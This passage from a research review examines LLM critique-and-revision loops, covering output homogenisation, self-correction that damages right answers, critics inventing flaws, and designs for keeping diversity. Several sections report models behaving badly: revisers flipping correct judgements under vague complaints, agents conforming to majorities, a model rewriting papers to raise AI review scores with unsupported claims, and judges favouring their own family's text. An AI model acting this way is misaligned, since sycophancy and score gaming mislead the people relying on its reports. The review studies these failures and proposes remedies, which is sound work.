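The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about the same as the random method, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. The second result is partly expected because the prompt specified a small mutation, but Gurkan and colleagues also found that prompts with similar meanings could have very different effects.

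Models differed just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The comparison used only one chain per model and prompt, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Like the abstracts, these chains show that each text stops taking new forms, but they don't show different texts becoming alike. Gurkan and colleagues cite an image experiment that did compare separate chains. Hintze and colleagues alternately turned images into captions and captions into images, and their 700 chains converged on 12 dominant visual themes. If text revision worked the same way, different drafts would end up in a few groups instead of one. It may not, because captioning an image discards much more information than editing a paragraph does.

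### Does the common direction come from pretraining?

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. The result is called a base model. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers to instructions, often followed by preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Any of these stages could make a model tend towards certain ways of writing. The prompt could also matter, since most people ask for a revision in similar words.

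The best evidence that pretraining causes this similarity comes from Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They tested base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The models gave varied answers when asked to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is …". But when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, and OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B mostly compared it to a thief.

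They also fine-tuned Llama on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that avoided the topics they planned to test. This was enough to produce a favourite metaphor for four of the five topics. Adding one example of a topic's favourite metaphor raised that metaphor's share to between 48 and 92 per cent. Adding one odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their own results weaken the claim that it can't introduce convergence, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies. Real fine-tuning data can contain millions of examples, with many repeated patterns. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used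 after pretraining.

### Or from later training?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at every stage. The developers had used one base model to train a "Think" version, an "Instruct" version and several versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

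| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Pretraining alone does not explain why three versions of one base model differ this much. The fine-tuning data seem to matter a great deal. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the diversity that Think had lost.

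However, some of the base model's variety consisted of wrong answers. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all of the base model's diversity in creative writing, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. It preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

The two studies' findings are compatible if pretraining determines which answers a model defaults to and later training determines how often it gives them. The base model's answers are varied when the prompt looks like an ordinary document, but much less so when it looks like the start of an assistant's reply.

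Preference training is the most commonly suggested cause, and the proposed mechanism is plausible. People who rank answers tend to prefer familiar-looking text, which is also the text a base model is most likely to produce. Training on their rankings would then make that text even more likely. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly suggest that training a model to please many people leads it to write whatever persuades most of them, but they did not test this.

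The evidence is mixed on which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. In the Olmo 3 results, preference training lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had already lost most of its diversity. Fortier and colleagues found that answers from four models were very similar after fine-tuning, before any preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data. Preference training therefore contributes to the loss of diversity in some models but can't be the only cause.

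Later training may also explain why models from different companies revise in the same direction. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and fully trained models from eight families for solutions to climate change. In the larger trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those in the base models. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. The estimate pools the eight families, so it doesn't show that every family moved this way.

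### How much is due to the prompt?

Every study of revised prose described here used the same instruction for many texts, which is an obvious reason for them to change in the same direction. In both the program chains and the student essays, a different prompt increased variety. The instruction to preserve an author's voice reduced the changes in style by a third.

The prompt seems to control how much a text changes more than the direction of the change. The stories changed just as much when the prompt said "rewrite" instead of "improve", so the word "improve" isn't the cause. The essays drifted even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections, so a request for large changes isn't the cause either.

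All the evidence about training comes from models writing new text, and van Nuenen says his experiment can't identify which part of training caused the changes he saw. The public Olmo 3 models would allow a direct test. Researchers could have the fine-tuned, preference-trained and final versions revise the same drafts with several prompts, and measure the distances between the drafts before and after revision. If the distances shrank more with each stage of training whatever the prompt, training would be the main cause. If they shrank only when every draft got the same prompt, the main cause would be the prompt's shared wording.

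## What goes wrong in critique-and-revision loops?

Besides making texts more alike, a critique round can damage a single text. It can replace a true claim with a false one, which lowers accuracy, or drop a relevant point, which lowers coverage. It can also use computation without improving anything. Most experiments on these failures use questions with known answers, so they provide more evidence about accuracy than about coverage.

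### Right answers become wrong

A model that reconsiders its answers will usually fix some mistakes and make some new ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. Then:

accuracy after revision = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r

Suppose revision repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers and damages 5 per cent of right ones. If half of the first answers were right, accuracy rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If 90 per cent were right, accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 per cent, because few wrong answers are left to repair and more right ones are damaged.

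The risk is greatest when the critic has no information that the writer lacked. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that unfair tests had often led researchers to overstate self-correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a scoring error that also inflates it. If a scoring program can't read a model's first answer because of its format, and the model then restates the same answer in a readable format, the program counts a correction. This error accounted for most of the apparent self-correction in models with up to 12 billion parameters.

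Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted both kinds of change in five models that reviewed their own answers. One task, SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge. The table gives percentages of all the questions in each test.

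| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 14.5 | 0.4 | 78.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.6 | 9.3 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

Claude Haiku lost more than a third of its right answers on BBEH, though its overall accuracy changed only slightly. DeepSeek lost well over half of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, though some of them were probably lucky guesses that it had no reason to keep. On SAT, where a model can check its own work, no model turned more than 2.1 per cent of the answers from right to wrong.

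Newer models still correct some errors and introduce others when they revise. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator make a recommendation invalid. In a review step, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations they had abandoned on the first turn. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can also recover from errors planted in their reasoning.

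Speech transcription gives a clear test of what outside information adds, because researchers can give the corrector the recording or withhold it. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models that corrected their own transcripts from the text alone changed 13 to 32 per cent of the error-free transcripts, depending on the collection. One model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the recording, the models changed only 1 to 3 per cent. They also repaired slightly fewer errors, but damage fell by more than repairs did. The exact rates are uncertain because few transcripts were error-free, and some of the changes affected only spelling.

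Another remedy is to give the corrector a more careful procedure. *CLFEC* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 1.1 edits per 100 characters in Chinese professional texts that contained no errors. An agent framework reduced the rate to 0.4.

### Critics invent problems or exaggerate them

Some developers require the critic to find a fixed number of faults. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a software project plan, name exactly three flaws in it and then revise it. They set a number so that the model could not return an empty critique and a reader could easily check whether it had finished the task.

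An LLM judge preferred the revised plan in all ten trials, but every trial used the same prompt, and the judge was also GPT-5. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the three flaws may have been matters of style. They didn't compare asking for a fixed number of flaws with an open-ended request.

Requiring a critic to name a fixed number of flaws becomes more harmful as the draft improves. Suppose a draft has four real flaws, and the critic must name three per round. At best, the critic names three real flaws in the first round, and the reviser fixes them. In the second round, the critic can name only one real flaw and has to invent two. Once the reviser fixes that last real flaw, all three flaws named in the third round are invented.

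Asking for harshness can have a similar effect. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had saved a note that a student wanted brutal criticism, then read a sound business argument that rejected having to choose between keeping customers and finding new ones. The model claimed the argument was flawed in all 10 trials with such notes and in none of the 10 without them. In one trial with the notes, it called the argument a straw man, whereas without them it praised the rejection of that choice as wise. This is a single example, but many critic personas ask for the same severity.

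AI reviewers exaggerate even without such instructions. Scientists working with Kim and colleagues judged 82 to 86 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. Of the scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. The reviews were still useful, because the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important than the best human reviewer's.

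Setting a maximum number of problems for a critic to list seems safer than requiring a fixed number. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 list up to 15 problems, it listed only about 7 on average, and their automatic judge accepted nearly all of them. They also tested OpenAIReview, a service that runs on Claude Opus 4.7 with no maximum. It listed almost 19 problems per paper, of which 58 per cent passed. Their own reviewer ran on the same model with a maximum of five, and 71 per cent of the problems it listed passed. The longer lists matched 41 per cent of the good human criticisms and the shorter ones 39 per cent, so most of the extra comments added little. The two systems also had different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

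The choice of critic matters too. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems. Three reviewers each accepted or rejected the same solutions, and the solver revised each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers repaired | Answers damaged | Final accuracy |
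|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| The solver itself | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The solver caught the most errors when it reviewed its own answers, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones (35 per cent). gpt-oss-20b caught fewer errors as a reviewer but produced the only statistically significant gain. The difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The system treated unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable. This lowered gpt-oss-20b's false rejection rate, though probably not by enough to explain the gap between its 2 per cent and the solver's 35 per cent.

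Invented problems are hard to count because a criticism that is missing from a reference list may still be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 criticisms that an LLM judge had failed to match to any limitation on such a list and rated 67 of them valid or plausible, although it was grading its own system. Critics can also be too lenient. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones, usually because they accepted the other model's framing without checking it.

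One proposed remedy is to train the critic on the results of its comments. The method in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a comment only if it names a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and that aspect of the text improves, so a comment about an invented flaw should receive no reward.

### The reviser gives in too easily

A problem invented by the critic wastes a round if the reviser ignores it and lowers accuracy if the reviser acts on it. In Tanveer's experiment, the solver changed only 3 of the 18 right answers it had rejected, all three to wrong ones. He attributes the low damage to inertia. But the solver changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers it had rejected, a far higher rate than for right answers.

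Other revisers give in to criticism more often. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with someone at the expense of accuracy. In one experiment, a model judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that named no failing case. The complaint lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code was right. Across the five models, 12.2 per cent of correct "requirement met" judgements flipped.

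Bui's remedy is to have the model write down the main claims in the work, the checks that support them and its confidence in each before it reads the criticism. If a complaint is vague and the model's confidence is high, the model keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the model checks it before changing anything.

One experiment gave five models criticism of finished reports and calculations. Each model received mistaken criticism of 15 good drafts and valid criticism of 5 flawed ones.

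| Procedure | Good drafts damaged, of 75 | Flawed drafts fixed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41 | 24 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 | 24 |
| Record written before reading the criticism | 9 | 23 |

The timing matters because a model that has already read the criticism tends to write a record that agrees with it. Telling the models to stand firm worked less well. In a separate test on exam questions, stronger instructions to do so led the models to reject more valid hints as well as more mistaken ones.

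Stronger models damaged fewer good drafts. Under the standard procedure, Gemini 3.5 Flash damaged all 15 and Gemini 4.0 Argon damaged none. But Argon still reversed about 10 per cent of its correct judgements in the code reviews.

These critics were simulated users whose mistaken complaints were mostly brief and gave no evidence. A persona critic usually gives reasons, which a reviser might find easier to check or harder to resist. The biology system that Byun and colleagues studied accepted most of its critic's demands, but nobody can tell how many it was wrong to accept.

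Agents also give in to one another. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) distinguishes debaters who drop correct answers to match the others from judges who repeat whichever answer sounds most polished. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured conformity in groups of ten identical small models that read one another's answers and then voted. In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time. Conformity was already high when each agent read only two other agents' answers.

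The vote also lost right answers that some agents had found. The share of problems that at least one agent had solved was up to 32 percentage points higher than the share the group got right. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and no assigned roles, so larger models or contrasting personas might do better.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents abandoned no fewer right answers when the prompt rewarded correctness over agreement. Training may work better. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models with different rewards for fixing a wrong answer, keeping a right one and abandoning a right one. This raised accuracy after criticism on three sets of science questions.

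### The score rises but the text doesn't improve

Some loops stop when the critic's score is high enough, so revisions may raise the score without improving the text. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models overrate their own outputs and that repeated self-refinement increases this bias. Pan and colleagues (2024) had one model edit essays and score them, and the model's scores rose while human ratings stalled or fell.

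Baumann and colleagues used 60 machine-learning papers to test whether a model could game AI review scores by rewriting a paper. They gave the model a paper's source file and an AI review, asked for a rewrite, and sent the result back to an AI reviewer. The rewriting model ran no new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer, the average score rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper.

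The rewrites contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "robust". Changes beyond style mostly added interpretations that the results did not support, which makes a paper less accurate. AI and human scores correlated only weakly (0.15), so a higher AI score is poor evidence that people would prefer the paper. Clearer writing could deserve a slightly higher score, but the study has no human ratings of the rewritten papers.

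GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than the Claude reviewer did. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text from its own family. But only GPT models did the rewriting, so GPT reviewers might raise scores more readily whichever model rewrites the text. The Claude reviewer also raised more scores than it lowered, so using a reviewer from another company didn't remove the upward shift.

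Models also don't always favor their own output. Tanveer's solver rejected its own right answers far more often than gpt-oss-20b did. Self-preference may be stronger when a model judges prose than when it checks a calculation.

Score gaming can also reduce the diversity of a set. The average embedding similarity between the papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting. The rewritten papers reported the same experiments, so the increase probably reflects more uniform style rather than ideas.

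### Merging comments makes the text vague or changes its aim

Critics with different personas can make demands that no single revision can meet. Suppose one item on the list about heat in cities is "Do neighbours lose touch when summer evenings are too hot to sit outside?" The three critics comment as follows:

- Theory: "This might explain why some districts cope better with heatwaves. Say how contact between neighbours protects people."
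- Applied: "A city could open cool public rooms in the evening. Ask whether they would help."
- Data: "Nobody records whether neighbours are in touch. Replace this with something a city already measures."

The reviser cannot both develop the question and replace it, so it might compromise with "To what extent could extreme heat affect aspects of community wellbeing, where suitable data exist?" None of the critics would object to that question, but it no longer specifies what a researcher should study.

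Alternatively, the reviser might follow the data critic and ask about ambulance calls. The new question is easier to answer, but the list loses its only point about social contact and shifts from heat, which the user asked about, towards existing records. If the data critics in all twenty users' loops object in the same way, the whole set loses the point about social contact, and both its coverage and its diversity fall.

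Adding critics makes this more likely if the reviser cuts everything that any critic wants removed. If each of k critics independently objects to a question with probability q, then:

chance that the question survives = (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is the probability that each critic objects to a question, an ordinary question with q = 0.05 has an 86 per cent chance of passing three critics, compared with 34 per cent for an unusual one with q = 0.3. These figures are only illustrative because they assume that critics object independently, which real critics do not. Still, a rule that lets any critic veto a question will usually favour safe ones.

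Freeman and colleagues found a related loss when one step of a system didn't receive the original request. A model extracted facts from a detailed request for a project plan, and a second call wrote the plan from those facts alone. The plans were well organised but often left out monitoring, documentation and security. The judge rated them worse than a direct answer in 41 of 100 trials and better in 34. The researchers then gave the second call the original request as a checklist, and the judge preferred the new plans in 8 of 10 trials. A reviser that sees only merged comments could lose requirements in the same way.

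Revision can also discard a good choice. Stav and colleagues had models play Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue must lead a partner to several target words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Most of the other models improved, so this was a weakness of one model on one task. Still, replacing nearly everything is a warning sign, especially in open-ended work where no test can show that the first version was good.

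Making a text longer and more cautious can improve it, because a hedge can correct an overconfident claim. It does harm when the new wording hides a disagreement between critics or replaces a specific point.

### Rounds that change nothing useful

Some rounds use more computation without improving accuracy. Tanveer's weakest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems itself. It accepted 98 of the 100 solutions and changed no final answers, but doubled the number of tokens. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests of small models, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as separate self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy.

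A reviser can also change an answer without correcting it. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tracked what happened when models changed an answer during debate or self-correction. Depending on the model and the test, 53 to 94 per cent of the new answers were wrong. Fewer than 2 per cent of the changes replaced a right answer, so in most cases the model had swapped one wrong answer for another. After five rounds of debate, GPT-4.1's accuracy on hard maths problems had barely changed, from 75.9 to 74.9 per cent, but on still harder competition problems it rose from 36.7 to 45.2 per cent.

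Knowing that an answer is wrong is therefore not enough to fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on a multiple-choice test, but their revisions did not reliably help. These experiments used older models or models with extended reasoning switched off, so current models may revise more successfully. A developer can check this by separately counting how often revision corrects a wrong answer, spoils a right one, or replaces one wrong answer with another, because all three can be frequent even when overall accuracy barely changes.

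## Which designs improve quality without losing coverage?

A system can limit the harm from revision by revising fewer drafts. Designs also differ in how much computation they use, so a fair comparison would give each the same amount. Few studies do this, and most measure quality or diversity instead of coverage.

### Refining a small, varied subset

Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, tested how to spend a limited amount of revision on a pool of rough research ideas. The goal was a strong portfolio, meaning the whole set of ideas that a researcher receives. An idea counts as a success only if an LLM judge scores it 6 or higher and it isn't a near-duplicate, so ten polished versions of one idea count once. The main measure is:

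cost per success = total tokens ÷ number of strong, distinct ideas

Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics, and every method drew on this same pool. Each method returned 50 ideas, five per topic. One method returned the first ideas in the pool unchanged, and another reranked the pool and returned the top ones unchanged. "Refine all" rewrote all 50 of its ideas, while three other methods rewrote 40 of theirs, four per topic. Each rewrite used a single call, with no separate critic. Zhang ran the experiment ten times.

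One of the subset methods chose its ideas at random. Another used maximal marginal relevance, a standard rule for picking items that are both promising and varied. It picks one idea at a time, always taking the highest score:

score = 0.65 × relevance − 0.35 × similarity to the closest idea already picked

An idea's relevance depends on its rank. An idea with a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.01, while a lower-ranked idea with a relevance of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.11, so the rule picks the lower-ranked idea. The remaining method first ran a lightweight check for weak ideas that looked fixable, then picked a varied subset of them.

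| Method | Ideas rewritten | Strong, distinct ideas | Near-duplicates | Total tokens | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ideas in the pool | 0 | 0 | 2.2% | 60,700 | – |
| Reranking | 0 | 0 | 7.2% | 77,400 | – |
| Refine all | 50 | 21.8 | 23.8% | 115,400 | 5,387 |
| Random subset | 40 | 22.2 | 18.6% | 105,000 | 4,859 |
| Varied subset | 40 | 23.7 | 17.2% | 105,200 | 4,492 |
| Weak but fixable subset | 40 | 22.4 | 19.0% | 113,300 | 5,181 |

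Reranking failed because it could only reorder ideas that were too vague to pass. One raw idea was the question of how to evaluate machine-written ideas for quality and cost using a collection of papers, with no method, baseline or plan for measuring the result. Reranking also chose ideas with a lower average score than the first ones in the pool (2.7 against 3.9), so the small model seems to have been bad at picking the better ones.

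Refining everything cost more only because the model rewrote ten more ideas. Near-duplicates rose from 2 per cent of the unrevised ideas to 24 per cent when the model rewrote all 50, but Ueda and colleagues found fewer near-duplicates after critique. Zhang's prompts may explain the difference, because they limited each topic to certain datasets, baselines and metrics and then asked for all of these in every rewritten idea.

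Zhang credits the varied subset's lower duplicate rate to not spending effort on similar ideas. But the subset methods apparently returned ten raw ideas alongside the 40 rewritten ones. Mixing 40 ideas at the "refine all" rate with ten at the raw rate would give a duplicate rate of about 19.5 per cent, close to the random subset's 18.6. Choosing a varied subset instead of a random one can therefore explain only the small further drop from 18.6 to 17.2 per cent.

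The random and varied subsets used almost the same number of tokens, so comparing them is fairest. The varied subset produced 1.5 more successes than the random one, but this difference could be due to chance (95 per cent interval −0.2 to 2.8). It also produced 1.9 more successes than "refine all" with 9 per cent fewer tokens, and the evidence for that difference is slightly stronger (0.2 to 3.6).

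The same small model wrote and judged the ideas, and it gave higher scores for details that the rewriting prompt had asked for. Four other models rated 72 ideas without being told which method had produced them. Rewritten ideas averaged 6.87 out of 9 and unrevised ones 5.31, but "refine all" (7.01) scored higher than the varied subset (6.77). Rewriting therefore probably improved individual ideas, while the case for a varied subset depends on the value of the set as a whole. Zhang had no reference list, so the study does not measure coverage.

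### Independent critics and the union of their comments

When several critics each list problems, a developer can keep every comment (the union) or only those the critics agree on. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to combine such lists, using 200 solutions to hard maths problems in which people had marked the wrong steps. Several models separately listed the errors in each solution, without rewriting it. The researchers then combined the lists by union, by majority vote, by having one model check and merge them, or by having the critics argue until a moderator found no new arguments.

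Majority voting did worst. It caught only 38 to 63 per cent of the wrong steps, because the critics seldom flagged exactly the same ones, although 86 to 93 per cent of the steps it flagged really were wrong. Taking the union, which counts every step that any critic flagged, gave most of the benefit of discussion. Discussion beat the union in four of six panels and lost in two. Most of the gain therefore came from having several independent readings, although a merged list is easier to use.

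A panel of critics can cost less than a single critic even when it uses more tokens. Wang and colleagues scored critics on both the share of wrong steps they caught and the share of right steps they left alone. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 80.3 when one model merged their lists and 82.3 after discussion, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 alone. The merged and discussion versions used 3.4 and 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus, but cost $6.50 and $12.35 for the 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for Opus. The researchers didn't give Opus several attempts, so they didn't compare the designs at equal token counts. A panel may also be unnecessary when one critic is very good, since GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone and a panel that added four other models reached only 84.4.

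Literature screening tests coverage more directly. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), screeners looked for the 316 papers that belonged in a review.

| Pair of screeners | Relevant papers in the union | Papers left to read |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer and a human team | 310 (98%) | 647 |
| One reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 307 (97%) | 648 |
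| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 (93%) | 820 |

The reviewer alone had found 262 and the team 260, so the union greatly improved coverage, but more than half of the papers it kept were irrelevant. The pair of models found fewer relevant papers and left more to read. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), different models agreed closely on which papers to include but were not very accurate, so combining them could correct few mistakes, which may explain this result.

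A union of criticisms also includes the invalid ones, so the merge step still needs a filter. That filter should remove wrong comments but keep valid ones that are unpopular. The voting prompt that Zhou and colleagues used gives each persona a fixed number of votes in favor and requires it to vote against all the remaining comments, so a valid comment can be rejected because the persona has no votes left.

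Chen and colleagues conclude that ideas are more diverse when agents write alone before a discussion, and when they are split into subgroups. Writing alone gave discussions their most varied start, but the advantage did not always last into the final proposals. For the subgroups, the researchers shuffled agents into small random groups and showed each agent only its own group's messages. This preserved more disagreement late in the discussion, but with the model o1-mini it made the proposals less diverse. In every case, one agent still merged the discussion into a single proposal. Keeping the separate drafts would avoid that merge, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

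### What the critics should contribute

Critics can improve a revision without writing any of it. Wang and colleagues had another model, nemotron-3-super, attempt 30 competition problems 64 times each, and a panel flagged 877 of the 1,920 solutions. For each flagged solution, the model attempted the problem again. Its prompt gave either just the locations of the suspected errors or the locations with an explanation and a severity rating.

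| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired, of 372 | Right answers damaged, of 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations only | 146 | 27 |
| Locations and explanations | 181 | 18 |

Explanations led to more repairs and less damage. No group tried again without feedback, so the experiment can't show how much either kind of comment added to a second attempt. It also concerns errors in a text, not missing points. For missing points, the best evidence is still that models usually add them once someone names them. None of these studies compared critics that only list missing points with critics that also rewrite.

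It is unclear whether using different models as critics helps. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b did at least as well as a mixed panel of five small and medium-sized open models, which scored 80.8. However, maths errors can be checked against right answers, and a shared blind spot may matter more when critics judge research questions. The choice of model to merge the lists deserves at least as much care as the choice of critics, because changing it moved the scores of the two open-model panels by about 6 points.

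Most of the evidence for giving critics different sources comes from systems that changed several things at once. The clearest exception is the study of research limitations, where an agent that had related papers helped only the stronger model.

### Diversity without critics

A developer who only wants varied outputs can prompt for them directly. In verbalized sampling, they prompt a model for several possible answers and its estimate of each one's probability. In negatively correlated sampling, they prompt it for a set of answers that differ from one another. Either method can produce twenty answers in one call, whereas twenty drafts with one round of critique and revision each take at least sixty calls.

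*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods against human work. The human work was 1,477 maths problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers on student essays. Six models wrote problems for the same units and comments on the same essays. The table gives the average embedding similarity for some of the models, where lower numbers mean more variety.

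| Author | Maths problems | Essay comments |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, verbalized sampling | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain prompt | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, verbalized sampling | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verbalized sampling | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The two diversity prompts lowered similarity by 28 per cent on average for the frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and by 12 per cent for the four open models. The frontier models' work was still more uniform than human work overall. Tan and colleagues put the remaining gap at 27 per cent, although their table implies about 15 per cent.

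Gemini's maths problems matched the human ones on this measure, but the models' wording became more varied without covering many more kinds of problem. Across the models, problems that just ask for a calculation fell from 81 to 64 per cent of the total, compared with 49 per cent in the human set. Problems that ask students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed extremely rare. When the researchers masked names and numbers, between a quarter and a half of the frontier models' gain in variety of wording disappeared.

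Training had similar limits. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the human examples, which lowered similarity by 21 per cent. Preference training that favoured human answers over model answers lowered it by 16 per cent. But after fine-tuning, only 75 per cent of the essay comments were both accurate and relevant. Calculation and construction tasks still made up 96 per cent of the maths problems.

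*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports a more hopeful result for tasks with plenty of human data. It measures how often two model answers to the same prompt match, as a ratio to the rate for human answers. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small models started with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough training examples all four came close to the human level of 1. However, survey answers are much simpler than lesson materials, and training on human answers can be expected to reproduce only the variety in those answers.

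Diversity prompting takes little compute, so it is the baseline that persona critics have to outperform. None of these studies compared the two on the same task with the same budget.

### When a person picks the experts

In some systems, a person chooses which critics to consult and which comments to use. In the PersonaFlow study by Liu and colleagues, 21 researchers developed research questions, first with one AI expert and then with several. They rated the critiques' helpfulness 3.78 out of 5 after one expert and 4.56 after several. Because the single expert always came first, some of the increase may come from practice or a better-developed question. The study also had no comparison system.

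The researchers' choices could also narrow the range of advice. Thirteen researchers edited expert personas to resemble themselves, and some added prestigious titles such as "CS Professor at Stanford". Liu and colleagues noticed that the questions tended to become narrow and even repetitive after many iterations.

*PERSPECTRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled test. Eighteen participants each wrote two short research proposals, one with Perspectra and one with a group chat. Both systems had expert agents that could search the literature. In Perspectra, participants could choose which experts joined a discussion thread, question their comments and start new threads. In the group chat, all the experts answered together.

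Participants revised their proposals 5.35 times on average with Perspectra and 2.19 times with the chat. GPT-5 compared the first and final versions on a seven-point scale, and the gains in clarity (0.87 vs. 0.39) and feasibility (0.56 vs. 0.23) were larger with Perspectra. The larger gain in overall quality (0.90 vs. 0.66) could be due to chance (p = 0.235). Participants' own ratings of coverage rose by 0.41 with Perspectra and 0.19 with the chat, but nobody checked the proposals against a reference list.

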